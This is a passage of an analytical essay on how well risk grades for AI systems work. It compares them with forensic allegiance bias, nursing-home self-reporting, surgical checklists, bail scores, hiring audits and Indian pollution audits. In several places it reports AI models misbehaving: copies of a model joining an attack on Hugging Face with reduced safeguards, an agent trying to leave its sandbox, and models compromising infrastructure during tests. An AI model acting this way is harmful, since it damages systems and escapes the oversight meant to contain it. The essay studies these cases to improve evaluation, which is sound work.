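| Accurate grades, safeguards for high grades | 4 | 2 |
| Random grades, safeguards for high grades | 22 | 1 |

With safeguards in place, the accurate scale looks backwards because low-graded agents cause twice as many incidents as high-graded ones. The random scale also looks backwards, but it leaves many dangerous agents in the low group, where nobody has added safeguards. Researchers could therefore learn a lot from incidents among low-graded systems if they knew roughly how often incidents would happen without grading.

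The effect of real safeguards may be even larger. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. Running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could cut the rate of such compromises more than a hundredfold. If only high-graded models had this protection, they could cause less harm in use than other models, even if they would be fifty times as dangerous without it.

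Researchers could allow for this by testing models of every grade without safeguards and counting their dangerous actions. They could then compare the grades with the risk before safeguards. But the Hugging Face attack began during a test of this kind, so they would need much stronger containment. Behaviour in a test also might not match behaviour in use.

Evaluators could also check the grades against attempts at harm instead of completed harm, much as FIRST counts attempts to exploit software flaws. An agent's failed attempt to leave its sandbox is still evidence about whether its grade was right. This works best with safeguards that block dangerous actions, because safeguards that discourage a model from trying would also lower the count.

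Another comparison is between projects just above and just below a threshold. Canadian projects that score 50% and 52% have similar scored risks but different duties, so a difference in later harm could show how much harm the extra duties prevent. The comparison would fail if departments had adjusted their answers to stay below the threshold. A regulator could avoid this problem by giving extra safeguards to a random half of the projects just below the threshold. The two halves would differ only by chance and by the safeguards, and no high-risk project would lose protection. The result might not apply to projects far above the threshold, where both the risks and the safeguards are different.

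All these studies would need a record of both the system's grade and the safeguards running at the time. The public version of Sol had safeguards against cyber misuse, but the copies that joined the attack on Hugging Face ran with reduced ones. A database that listed Sol only as a High model would not distinguish between the two versions.

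## Do assessors shade grades when something depends on them?

The fourth camp predicts that assessors give lower grades when a high grade would be bad for them. The clearest test is to give different assessors the same case and vary only which side they are told they are on.

Courts are a natural place to test this. When an American state wants to keep a sex offender confined after his sentence ends, the prosecution and the defence may each hire an expert to score how dangerous he is. Both use the same published instruments, and professional ethics require both to be objective.

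### The same offenders, scored for opposite sides

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders from their case files. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the setup. The researchers gave the experts free training in two instruments and invited them back three weeks later to work on what sounded like a real case, at $100 per file. A retired lawyer spoke to the experts for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. All the experts scored the same three offenders, and some also scored a fourth. Only four experts guessed that the case was an experiment.

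The PCL-R measures psychopathic traits on a scale from 0 to 40 and relies heavily on clinical judgement. The Static-99, which estimates how likely a sex offender is to reoffend, is more structured. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the three offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap on the Static-99 was smaller but in the same direction.

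Murrie and colleagues report effect sizes (d) of up to 0.85, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. According to Boccaccini, normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. Comparing these two figures probably overstates the effect of allegiance, because even experts hired by neither side may differ by more than the instrument's published error. If the scores follow a bell curve, removing the three-point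 average gap between the sides but keeping the same spread would still leave the prosecution's score more than six points higher in about 13% of pairs. On this rough calculation, allegiance about doubled the number of such gaps.

A three-point shift matters most near a threshold. On the PCL-R, the usual cutoff for psychopathy is 30. If prosecution experts gave an offender 30 on average and defence experts gave him 27, with the same spread as before, about half of the prosecution experts would score him at or above the cutoff, but only about a fifth of the defence experts would. For an offender who scores around 20, the same shift would hardly ever change the category.

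The pressure in the experiment was mild. The experts had met the lawyer once, and he offered them no bonus for a helpful score. A product team that grades its own AI agent has a larger stake, so its bias might be larger, although the experiment can't show by how much. But unlike the experts, the team has to keep working with the system after grading it, which might make some people more careful.

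The experts didn't recognise the bias in themselves, even after the researchers had sent them their scores for comparison. Public employees thought private practitioners would be vulnerable to it, older experts blamed younger ones, and newcomers blamed the experienced. Neither experience nor specialty predicted the differences. An assessor who sincerely promises to be objective may therefore still shade a grade.

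### What a stricter scale leaves open

Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* attributes the smaller effect on the Static-99 to its structure, which leaves less room for subjective judgement. This supports Murphy and Matthews's idea of replacing broad questions about AI risk with ones that have checkable answers. But the PCL-R and the Static-99 also measure different things, so structure may not fully explain the difference. Even on the Static-99, the prosecution's score was more than two standard errors higher in 18% to 20% of pairs.

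Evaluators who can't change a score can still choose how to present it. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* found that evaluators in real cases prefer to report a revised version of the instrument. Defence evaluators were more likely to favour five-year reoffending rates from a routine sample of offenders, while prosecution evaluators were more likely to favour ten-year rates from a high-risk sample. Each choice makes the same score look better for the evaluator's side. Evaluators from state agencies were not neutral either, and reported scores more like prosecution evaluators than defence evaluators.

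Bias can also affect the evidence that accompanies a grade. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 people with some training in judging witness statements a summary of a child sexual abuse case, and told each of them that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court had hired them. The three groups' ratings of the statement's credibility did not differ significantly, but participants hired by the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the statement than those hired by the victim's side.

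Half of the participants also used a structured method, comparing each piece of evidence with several competing explanations. The method had no significant effect on the ratings or the choice of evidence. The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed small ones, and more than half of the participants were students.

This kind of bias would be easy to miss in an AI review. Two reviewers might both give an agent a 2 for autonomy, but one could write mostly about its approval steps and the other mostly about the times it ignored them. A committee that relied on the written summaries might approve the agent after reading the first and reject it after reading the second, although the grades were identical.

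Studies don't always find allegiance bias. Otzipka and Volbert describe one earlier team that produced it with letters from opposing parties and another that tried the same approach and failed. They also cite work in which the bias was most noticeable when the evidence was ambiguous, as one would expect if assessors were shading their grades.

Researchers could run the forensic experiment on assessors of AI systems by giving them all the same design documents and telling half that they work for the vendor and the other half that they work for a customer. They would need about 22 assessors on each side for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.85 standard deviations, and about 175 on each side for an effect of 0.3.

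### Nursing homes that report on themselves

The forensic experiment isolates a cause but covers only a few cases. American nursing homes provide evidence on a much larger scale. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, gives each home an overall rating from one to five stars. In the system's early years, inspectors set a baseline rating, which the home's self-reported staffing and quality figures could then raise or lower by up to two stars.

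*Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) covers 1,219 nursing homes in California from 2009 to 2013. The share of homes with four or five stars for self-reported quality rose from about 40% to 60%, while the distribution of inspection stars stayed the same. Homes had a financial reason to report good figures. Those with three stars overall made an average profit of $10.44 per patient per day, compared with $16.88 for those with five. For a home with 100 residents, the difference is about $235,000 a year.

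The contrast between rising self-reports and flat inspection results is weak evidence that nursing homes inflate their self-reports, because CMS awards inspection stars on a curve within each state. The distribution of those stars would stay about the same even if every home improved.

Han and colleagues also found that homes with more profit to gain were more likely to add stars through self-reporting. Part of this link follows from how they measured the incentive, which was the extra profit a home could earn by moving from its inspection rating to the highest overall rating it could reach. On this measure, a home with five inspection stars has no incentive and cannot add a star, while a home with three has the largest incentive and can add two. The measured incentive would therefore tend to rise with added stars even if every home reported honestly.

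They also found that self-reported stars had a correlation of only about 0.2 with inspection stars in the same year, and a slightly negative one with inspection stars the year after. Complaints, their measure of quality, differed significantly among homes with the same overall rating but not among homes with the same inspection rating. The extra stars that homes gained by self-reporting were therefore a poor guide to how well they treated patients.

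The journal version, *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018), identified only 6% to 8.5% of homes in a group classed as suspect as likely to have inflated their figures. This estimate depends on a statistical model, and none of the homes admitted doing so.

### Falls that homes did not report

Hospital records allow a more direct check. If a nursing-home resident falls, breaks a hip and goes to hospital, the hospital bills Medicare and the home must record the fall, so researchers can compare the two sets of records. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that homes had left out 43% of such falls among residents enrolled in Medicare. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported them.

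*Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) used the same approach on 13,179 homes from 2011 to 2017. The homes reported 60% of almost 99,000 serious falls. The table compares homes that reported few of their long-stay residents' falls with homes that reported most of them.

| | Reported under 50% of falls | Reported over 80% of falls |
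|---|---|---|
| Average share of falls reported | 33% | 94% |
| Hospital stays for serious falls, per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Published fall measure (lower is better) | 2.63 | 3.71 |
| Stars for quality, largely self-reported | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Stars from inspectors | 2.69 | 2.84 |

Residents in the two groups of homes went to hospital for serious falls at almost the same rate, but the homes that reported fewer of these falls, for whatever reason, looked much safer on the published measure. Those homes also had slightly higher star ratings for quality and slightly lower ones from inspectors.

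The omissions may not all be deliberate. Sanghavi and Chen found that in states where homes reported a larger share of their falls, they reported a smaller share of their severe bedsores. If homes were hiding bad news on purpose, those that left out falls should also have left out bedsores, since both affect the ratings. State averages can hide what individual homes do, but the pattern is hard to explain by dishonesty alone.

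Another reason to suspect carelessness is HHS OIG's finding that homes left out falls more often for short-stay residents than for long-stay ones. According to Sanghavi and Chen, the public website had a measure of serious falls only for long-stay residents. If that was still true in the period the inspector general examined, homes left out falls more often where they had less to gain from it. For-profit homes and chains had the worst reporting, which might reflect a stronger interest in good scores or worse record-keeping.

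An AI company's count of its own incidents has the same weakness. A low number could mean that its systems rarely cause harm or that its staff rarely write incidents down, and a reader can't tell which without another record.

### Pledges to pause

AI companies can also respond to an inconvenient grade by changing what the grade requires them to do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of how companies have treated such obligations. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine AI companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas.

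According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. The detailed findings attribute the specific criticisms to individual reviewers:

- Anthropic, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, which depends on what competitors do.
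- OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.
- Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta has also retreated from its commitments.

One reviewer thought that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The argument for making a pause depend on competitors is that if a careful company stops alone, its rivals may build the same dangerous model a few months later with fewer precautions. The company would lose money and influence, and the public might be no safer. The reviewers object that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom, because if four companies each agree to pause only when the other three do, none of them has to pause first.

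The companies' recent public statements have the same structure. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But these offers apply only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that others can verify. The proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ends.

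None of this shows that the companies shaded a grade. A company can grade its model accurately and then loosen the duty that follows from the grade. Its later grades may even be more accurate, because a high grade restricts it less, but they can also be less useful for the same reason. If OpenAI's Critical level had meant a ban on release, the committee that graded Astra would have been under much more pressure to choose High.

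### New knowledge or a convenient moment?

Developers have good reasons to revise their scales. Someone who wrote a threshold in 2023 had to guess which abilities would matter, and later tests may have shown that one of them gives attackers little help. In that case, moving the threshold improves the scale. The same change is harder to justify if the developer makes it because its next model is about to cross the threshold and would be expensive to hold back.

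Timing alone can't show which of these happened. Developers learn most about a dangerous ability when their models start to acquire it, so even honest revisions will often come just before a model reaches the threshold. A dated record of when someone first proposed the change, and what the test results were then, would be more useful evidence. A proposal made before the results came in is less suspicious than one made the week after.

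The reason for a change also matters. If the reason is that a model is less dangerous than people feared, assessors can test that claim, for example by checking whether novices with access to the model do better at a dangerous task than novices without it. The same reasoning should apply to other companies' models and to older ones. If it helps only the model awaiting release, the change was more likely made for convenience.

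A condition about competitors belongs in neither category. A company that adds one is claiming that stopping alone wouldn't be worthwhile, not that its model is less dangerous or that the old threshold was wrong. Evidence about what rivals would do could therefore justify the change, but evidence about the model's abilities can't.

The direction of successive revisions is another clue. If honest revisions were equally likely to tighten or loosen a rule, six in a row would all loosen it only 1.6% of the time. But developers may have set their first thresholds cautiously because they knew so little, and honest revisions would then mostly loosen them. Four companies have retreated from pause pledges, but each was watching the others, so their retreats are not four independent pieces of evidence.

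The most informative step would be to grade the next model under both the old and new rules and publish the results. If the model gets the same level and duties either way, the revision made no practical difference to it. If the old rules would have blocked the release, the company would have to explain why the new ones are better.

This works only if the rules are precise enough to be applied the same way twice. The Index's reviewers complain that companies rarely express their thresholds as numbers, so outsiders can't tell which evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. A company whose threshold is "meaningful help to a novice" can start to interpret that phrase more leniently without editing the document, whereas a change in a numerical threshold from 50% to 60% would be visible in the text.

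### How the Index reaches its own grades

The Index has limits, like the scales it criticises. It grades companies rather than AI systems, so it can't show whether any particular model got the right risk level. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the release of Astra.

The institute sent all nine companies a survey, and five replied.

| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade | Answered the survey |
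|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

Every company that answered the survey scored higher than every company that didn't. Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them, but an answer also gives reviewers more to reward. Taking part also affects the score directly, because it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. With equal weights, that indicator could add about 0.07 points to the overall score. This is enough to explain Z.ai's narrow lead over Alibaba Cloud, but far too little to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

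In contrast to Canada's rule for unknown answers, companies that disclose nothing to the Index tend to get a worse grade. This gives companies a reason to disclose more, but the Future of Life Institute accepts that an F may reflect poor safety, poor disclosure or both. It also says that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. The reviewers are independent, but much of their evidence comes from the companies they grade, much as nursing homes supplied their own quality figures.

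Small differences can also change the final grades. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, the grade it got in the previous edition. If all seven reviewers graded a given area, one of them raising OpenAI's grade there from a C to a B would have added about 0.024 to its overall score, roughly enough for a C+. The report's scorecard gives OpenAI a C, but its results section gives it a C+. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how well they agreed.

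The reviewers may also have started with similar views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long called for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a statement the institute published alongside the results.

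The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but people can be biased without anyone paying them to be. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists which side they would work for in death-penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution. Their support for the death penalty averaged 2.04 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.33 among the 140 who would work for either side or the court. Similarly, the researchers who worry most about AI may be the most willing to grade AI companies for a group that campaigns on the subject.

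That possibility doesn't make the grades wrong. The institute published the evidence it gave the reviewers, so the companies could check the grades by picking a second panel, giving it the same evidence and comparing the results. If both panels gave Mistral an F, the first panel's views would matter less.

Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the Index penalises open-weight models even though customers, who can download and modify these models, can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair criticism of some indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once they have their own copy. But customers who can add controls can also remove them, so the lower grade may partly reflect a real risk. The objection also doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework,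 since a company can release its models openly and still publish one.

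## Do graded checklists change what people do?

Even an honest and accurate grade prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Suppose a bank requires an outside review of every AI agent graded High. A dangerous agent can still miss its review in four ways:

- Nobody fills in the form, so the agent has no grade.
- Someone fills in the form by rote, without looking at the agent.
- The form gives a High grade, but a manager overrides it and treats the agent as Medium.
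- Everyone accepts the High grade, but the bank never hires a reviewer.

The bank needs to know which of these failures is happening, because a fix for one can make another worse. For example, if it presses teams to submit missing forms, people may fill in more of them by rote. There is little direct evidence about forms for AI systems, so the best evidence on the first two failures comes from surgery, and the best on overrides comes from criminal courts.

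### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization published its surgical safety checklist in 2009. It lists steps for the team to carry out at three points in an operation, and it gives no grades. Before the anaesthetic, the team confirms details such as the patient's identity and allergies. Before the first cut, it confirms the identity again and checks whether the patient needs antibiotics. Before the surgeons leave the room, it counts the instruments, sponges and needles.

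Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries and reported the results in 2009. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. Five years later, David Urbach and colleagues compared results at 101 hospitals in Ontario before and after they adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

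Several differences between the two studies could explain this. The eight hospitals had volunteered and trained their teams, and their staff knew researchers were watching. They also started with twice Ontario's death rate, which left more room to improve. And because Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, some of the fall may have had other causes.

Another explanation is that many teams have the checklist but don't carry it out. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but such reports can be misleading. Hospitals in Colorado said the checklist was standard practice. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (2015), Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues sent trained observers to ten of them and, after 854 observations, judged compliance to be suboptimal.

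### Forms on file and steps carried out

Some teams never use the form. Melekie and Getahun (2015), in *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room*, found that staff at an Ethiopian hospital used the checklist in 39.7% of 282 operations. At another hospital, *Compliance of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist at a Pediatric Surgical Unit* found full compliance in 38.6% of 267 cases, partial compliance in 25.8% and none in 35.6%.

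A hospital that only counts forms would miss the partial cases. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, found the form in 93% of patients' charts, but staff had ticked every item only 22% of the time. The paper also cites an Australian study in which teams used the checklist at the start of 99% of operations and at the end of only 2%. It suggests that people are unsure when to do the final part, because nothing specific in the operation prompts it. (The paediatric unit is an exception, since its staff completed the final part more often than the one before the first cut.)

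A fully ticked form doesn't prove that anyone did the checks, and only someone in the room can tell whether they did. In interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, several health professionals said that colleagues marked the checklist as complete when it wasn't.

The gynaecology paper also cites a result from van Klei and colleagues that helps reconcile the eight hospitals with Ontario. Compared with not using the checklist, the odds of death were 56% lower when teams completed it, but about the same when they left it incomplete. If these figures show the checklist's true effect, and teams complete it 22% of the time, as in the gynaecology study, deaths would fall by only about 12% overall. The fall in Ontario was about 8%, with a margin of error that easily includes 12%.

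So the checklist may work well when teams carry it out but still have little effect across a whole province. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, likewise say that infrequent and poor use probably limits its effect.

But van Klei's figures may overstate the benefit of completing the checklist. A team is more likely to skip items when a patient is bleeding badly, and such a patient is also more likely to die. The link between incomplete forms and deaths would then partly reflect how sick the patients were. In Ontario, teams may not have carried out the checklist, or it may do less than the early results suggested, and the evidence doesn't rule out either explanation.

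An organisation that reports risk forms for 93% of its AI agents has shown that the forms exist, but not that anyone examined the agents. To find that out, it would have to watch some assessments, as the Colorado researchers did, or repeat a sample of them.

### Judges who override the score

Many American courts use a score to estimate whether a defendant released before trial will miss a hearing or commit another offence. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider the score and made release without cash bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could still depart from that default.

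Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail at first, then gradually returned towards their old habits. By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020). The research director of a Kentucky policy centre told the outlet that judges often disregarded the assessment. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and they faced no penalty for ignoring them.

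The Intercept also describes a 2019 study in which judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson attributes this to judges reading "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones. The middle grade therefore had no fixed meaning for judges, even if the people who assigned it had followed the same rules every time. A "Medium" grade for an AI agent could have the same problem if one manager reads it as "approve" and another as "wait".

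Sarah Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across eight jurisdictions and found that the officers who administer risk assessments can override them, as judges can. A study that compared only the judge's decision with the final recommendation could miss the officers' overrides.

A judge can be right to override a score. He may know that a defendant has just lost his home, or that the only witness against the defendant has been getting threats, and the score may include neither fact. But in the studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed, fixed rules predicted slightly better than experts on average, so judges who override most of the time probably lose some accuracy. Courts could check this by comparing what happened after overrides with what happened when judges followed the score in similar cases.

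Scores can influence decisions even when judges are free to ignore them. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined risk scores in felony sentencing. After the scores were introduced, sentences got longer for defendants with higher scores and shorter for those with lower scores. This result and the early change in Kentucky are good evidence of that influence, though the Kentucky case also shows that it can fade when nobody maintains it.

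### New York's hiring law

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for racial and gender bias, and must publish the results. The employer must also tell applicants about the software.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate.

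In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the web pages of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. The study counted 18 employers with an audit and 13 with a notice, including two audits that the researchers found by writing to the employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

That is a rate of 5%, but it doesn't mean that the other 95% broke the law. The paper lists seven possible reasons for a missing audit:

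- The employer doesn't use such software.
- It uses the software but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its software.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has decided not to publish it.
- It has an audit, and sends applicants the notice by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

The third and most troublesome reason is that whether an employer needs an audit can depend on how it describes its own hiring process. The law applies if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

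The authors call this "null compliance", which means that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The 14 audits would mean 70% compliance if 20 of the 267 employers used software that the law covers, but only 7% if 200 did. Even a published audit doesn't prove that the law applied, since cautious employers sometimes publish one anyway. One prefaced its audit with a disclaimer that its software wasn't covered.

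Later counts have the same gap. Gerchick et al. (2025) tried to collect every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, but nobody knows how many there should have been.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require an employer to fix or stop using software that fails the 0.8 test. But a low ratio could help someone sue the employer under federal law, so an employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail that test. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, although it may have done so because it stopped using the software in New York.

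The penalty for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, which the paper puts at up to $547,500 a year. An employer that expects a 1% chance of paying the maximum would pay about $5,500 on average, far less than a discrimination lawsuit could cost.

Enforcement has been weak enough to make such low odds believable. Timko and Schmidt summarise a state comptroller's review covering July 2023 to June 2025 in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their consultancy sells help with these audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.) The city had examined 32 companies and found few problems, while the comptroller found 17 potential violations in the same material. Most of the comptroller's test complaints never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

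*Null Compliance* says that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the comptroller found that it may do so but rarely does. The department denied that there was evidence of widespread violations and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but wouldn't commit to looking for violations that nobody had complained about.

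The law did change at least one decision. An employer told the researchers that it complies by not using covered software for jobs in New York City, though it uses the software elsewhere. Nobody knows whether this is any fairer to its New York applicants, because employers don't have to audit human recruiters.

### Canada's published assessments

Canada's questionnaire has been compulsory since April 2019 for the automated decision systems that the rules cover. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, counted 22 published assessments by August 2024, nearly half from the immigration department, but she too gives no count of the systems that need one. Those 22 could be almost all of the required assessments or a small fraction. The immigration department could be using more automation than other departments or just publishing more of its forms.

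A list of every federal system that makes or supports decisions about people would settle this, if it included the systems that departments consider exempt and their reasons. Otherwise, a department could reduce the number of assessments it has to do by leaving systems off the list.

The published forms have helped outsiders. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer and critic of the process, was surprised to find a detailed analysis by gender and age alongside the assessment of a tool that sorts work-permit applications. According to Kaye, the analysis helped lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the system categorises applicants. This benefit came from the supporting document, not the level, and it doesn't show that the assessment changed how officials built or used the tool.

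Officials at the Treasury Board, which runs the process, say that the assessments have improved. IT departments often completed the early ones alone, but government departments now involve lawyers and subject specialists. The board's team offers advice, but departments don't have to work with the team.

### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest recent case of a company restricting its own AI model after grading it. In August 2026, when a Critical rating was still a possibility, the company paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. In September, after rating Astra Critical, it limited access to the model's hacking abilities.

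The grade seems to have affected the timing, since OpenAI acted before it had confirmed the level. A company without defined levels could have kept testing until the evidence was clear. Grading cybersecurity separately also drew attention to hacking, so OpenAI could limit the dangerous abilities and release the rest of the model.

But the grade didn't determine how strict the restrictions would be. OpenAI had not defined its safeguards for Critical before Astra, so the company that wanted to release the model also decided what would make the release acceptable.

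The July attack on Hugging Face probably had a large influence too. OpenAI began to require reasoning monitors in such tests only after the attack, although Sol was already graded High. The requirement covers models at least as capable as Sol, whatever their grade, so the attack explains it better than the scale does.

The effect of public pressure is harder to separate from that of the attack. OpenAI and two outside firms published their findings about Hugging Face a few days before OpenAI decided on Astra's level. Releasing a stronger hacking model without new restrictions would have been difficult then, even with a different scale or no scale at all.

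OpenAI's earlier decision to rate GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution is better evidence that the grade matters by itself. That decision came five months before the attack, so the scale can prompt precautions without a public incident. It is less clear that the scale could have made OpenAI pause work on a flagship model without such an incident.

### When a grade changes a decision

These cases suggest that a grade changes what people do only if it has a fixed consequence, a named decision-maker and a penalty for departing from it, although none of the studies varied these conditions one at a time.

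If the consequence of a grade is fixed in advance, people don't have to negotiate it once they know the grade. A New York employer with an impact ratio of 0.7 has to publish the figure, but the local law doesn't specify what it must do about the software. A Canadian department with a Level III system at least knows what kind of peer review it needs. The consequence also has to be specific, and OpenAI didn't define its safeguards for the Critical level. Even then, a company can rewrite the consequence, as several developers did with their pledges to pause.

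A specific person also needs to make the decision at a set point. Surgical teams may neglect the last part of their checklist because it has no set time. In a company, "the team will review the risk before launch" can fail for the same reason. It is better to name the person who must approve the agent before it gets access to live payments, since the agent can't start work until that person decides.

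Naming the person responsible for a decision isn't enough to make them follow the scores, though. Every Kentucky bail decision had a judge's name on it, and judges still followed the scores less over time. They faced no penalty for departing from the scores, but they could face public anger if they released a defendant who then committed a serious crime. Managers of AI products usually face the opposite pressure, to avoid a delay.

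Instead of fining a manager who overrides a High grade, an organisation could require them to write down the reason and defend it to someone who doesn't share the launch deadline. This would take a manager with a good reason an hour or so, and the organisation could later check whether agents whose grades were overridden caused more trouble than the others. If overriding a grade is too burdensome, people will follow grades they know to be wrong, or push harder for a lower grade at the start.

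## Which safeguards make scores harder to game?

The best evidence that a safeguard can stop assessors from biasing their results comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers changed who picked and paid the auditors, then measured the auditors' accuracy and the plants' emissions.

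### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas. The rules looked strict because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

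Auditors filed false reports anyway. Many probably skipped some measurements, because plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. They also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, when only 19% were in that range. An invented reading just under the limit lets the plant pass without looking suspiciously low.

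The experiment covered 473 plants. About half stayed with the old system, and the researchers made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not which plants the colleges would visit.
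- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. But auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the particle limit, when the true share was 14%.

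The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong, puts the average drop at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so the result wasn't due to better auditors.

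Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would win customers despite the back-checks. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could bribe the auditor it was given. Higher pay alone was probably not enough. The pool paid 21,000 rupees more per audit than plants did, but measuring properly added an estimated 26,000 to an auditor's costs, so a typical auditor with no fear of being caught would have made more money by inventing the readings.

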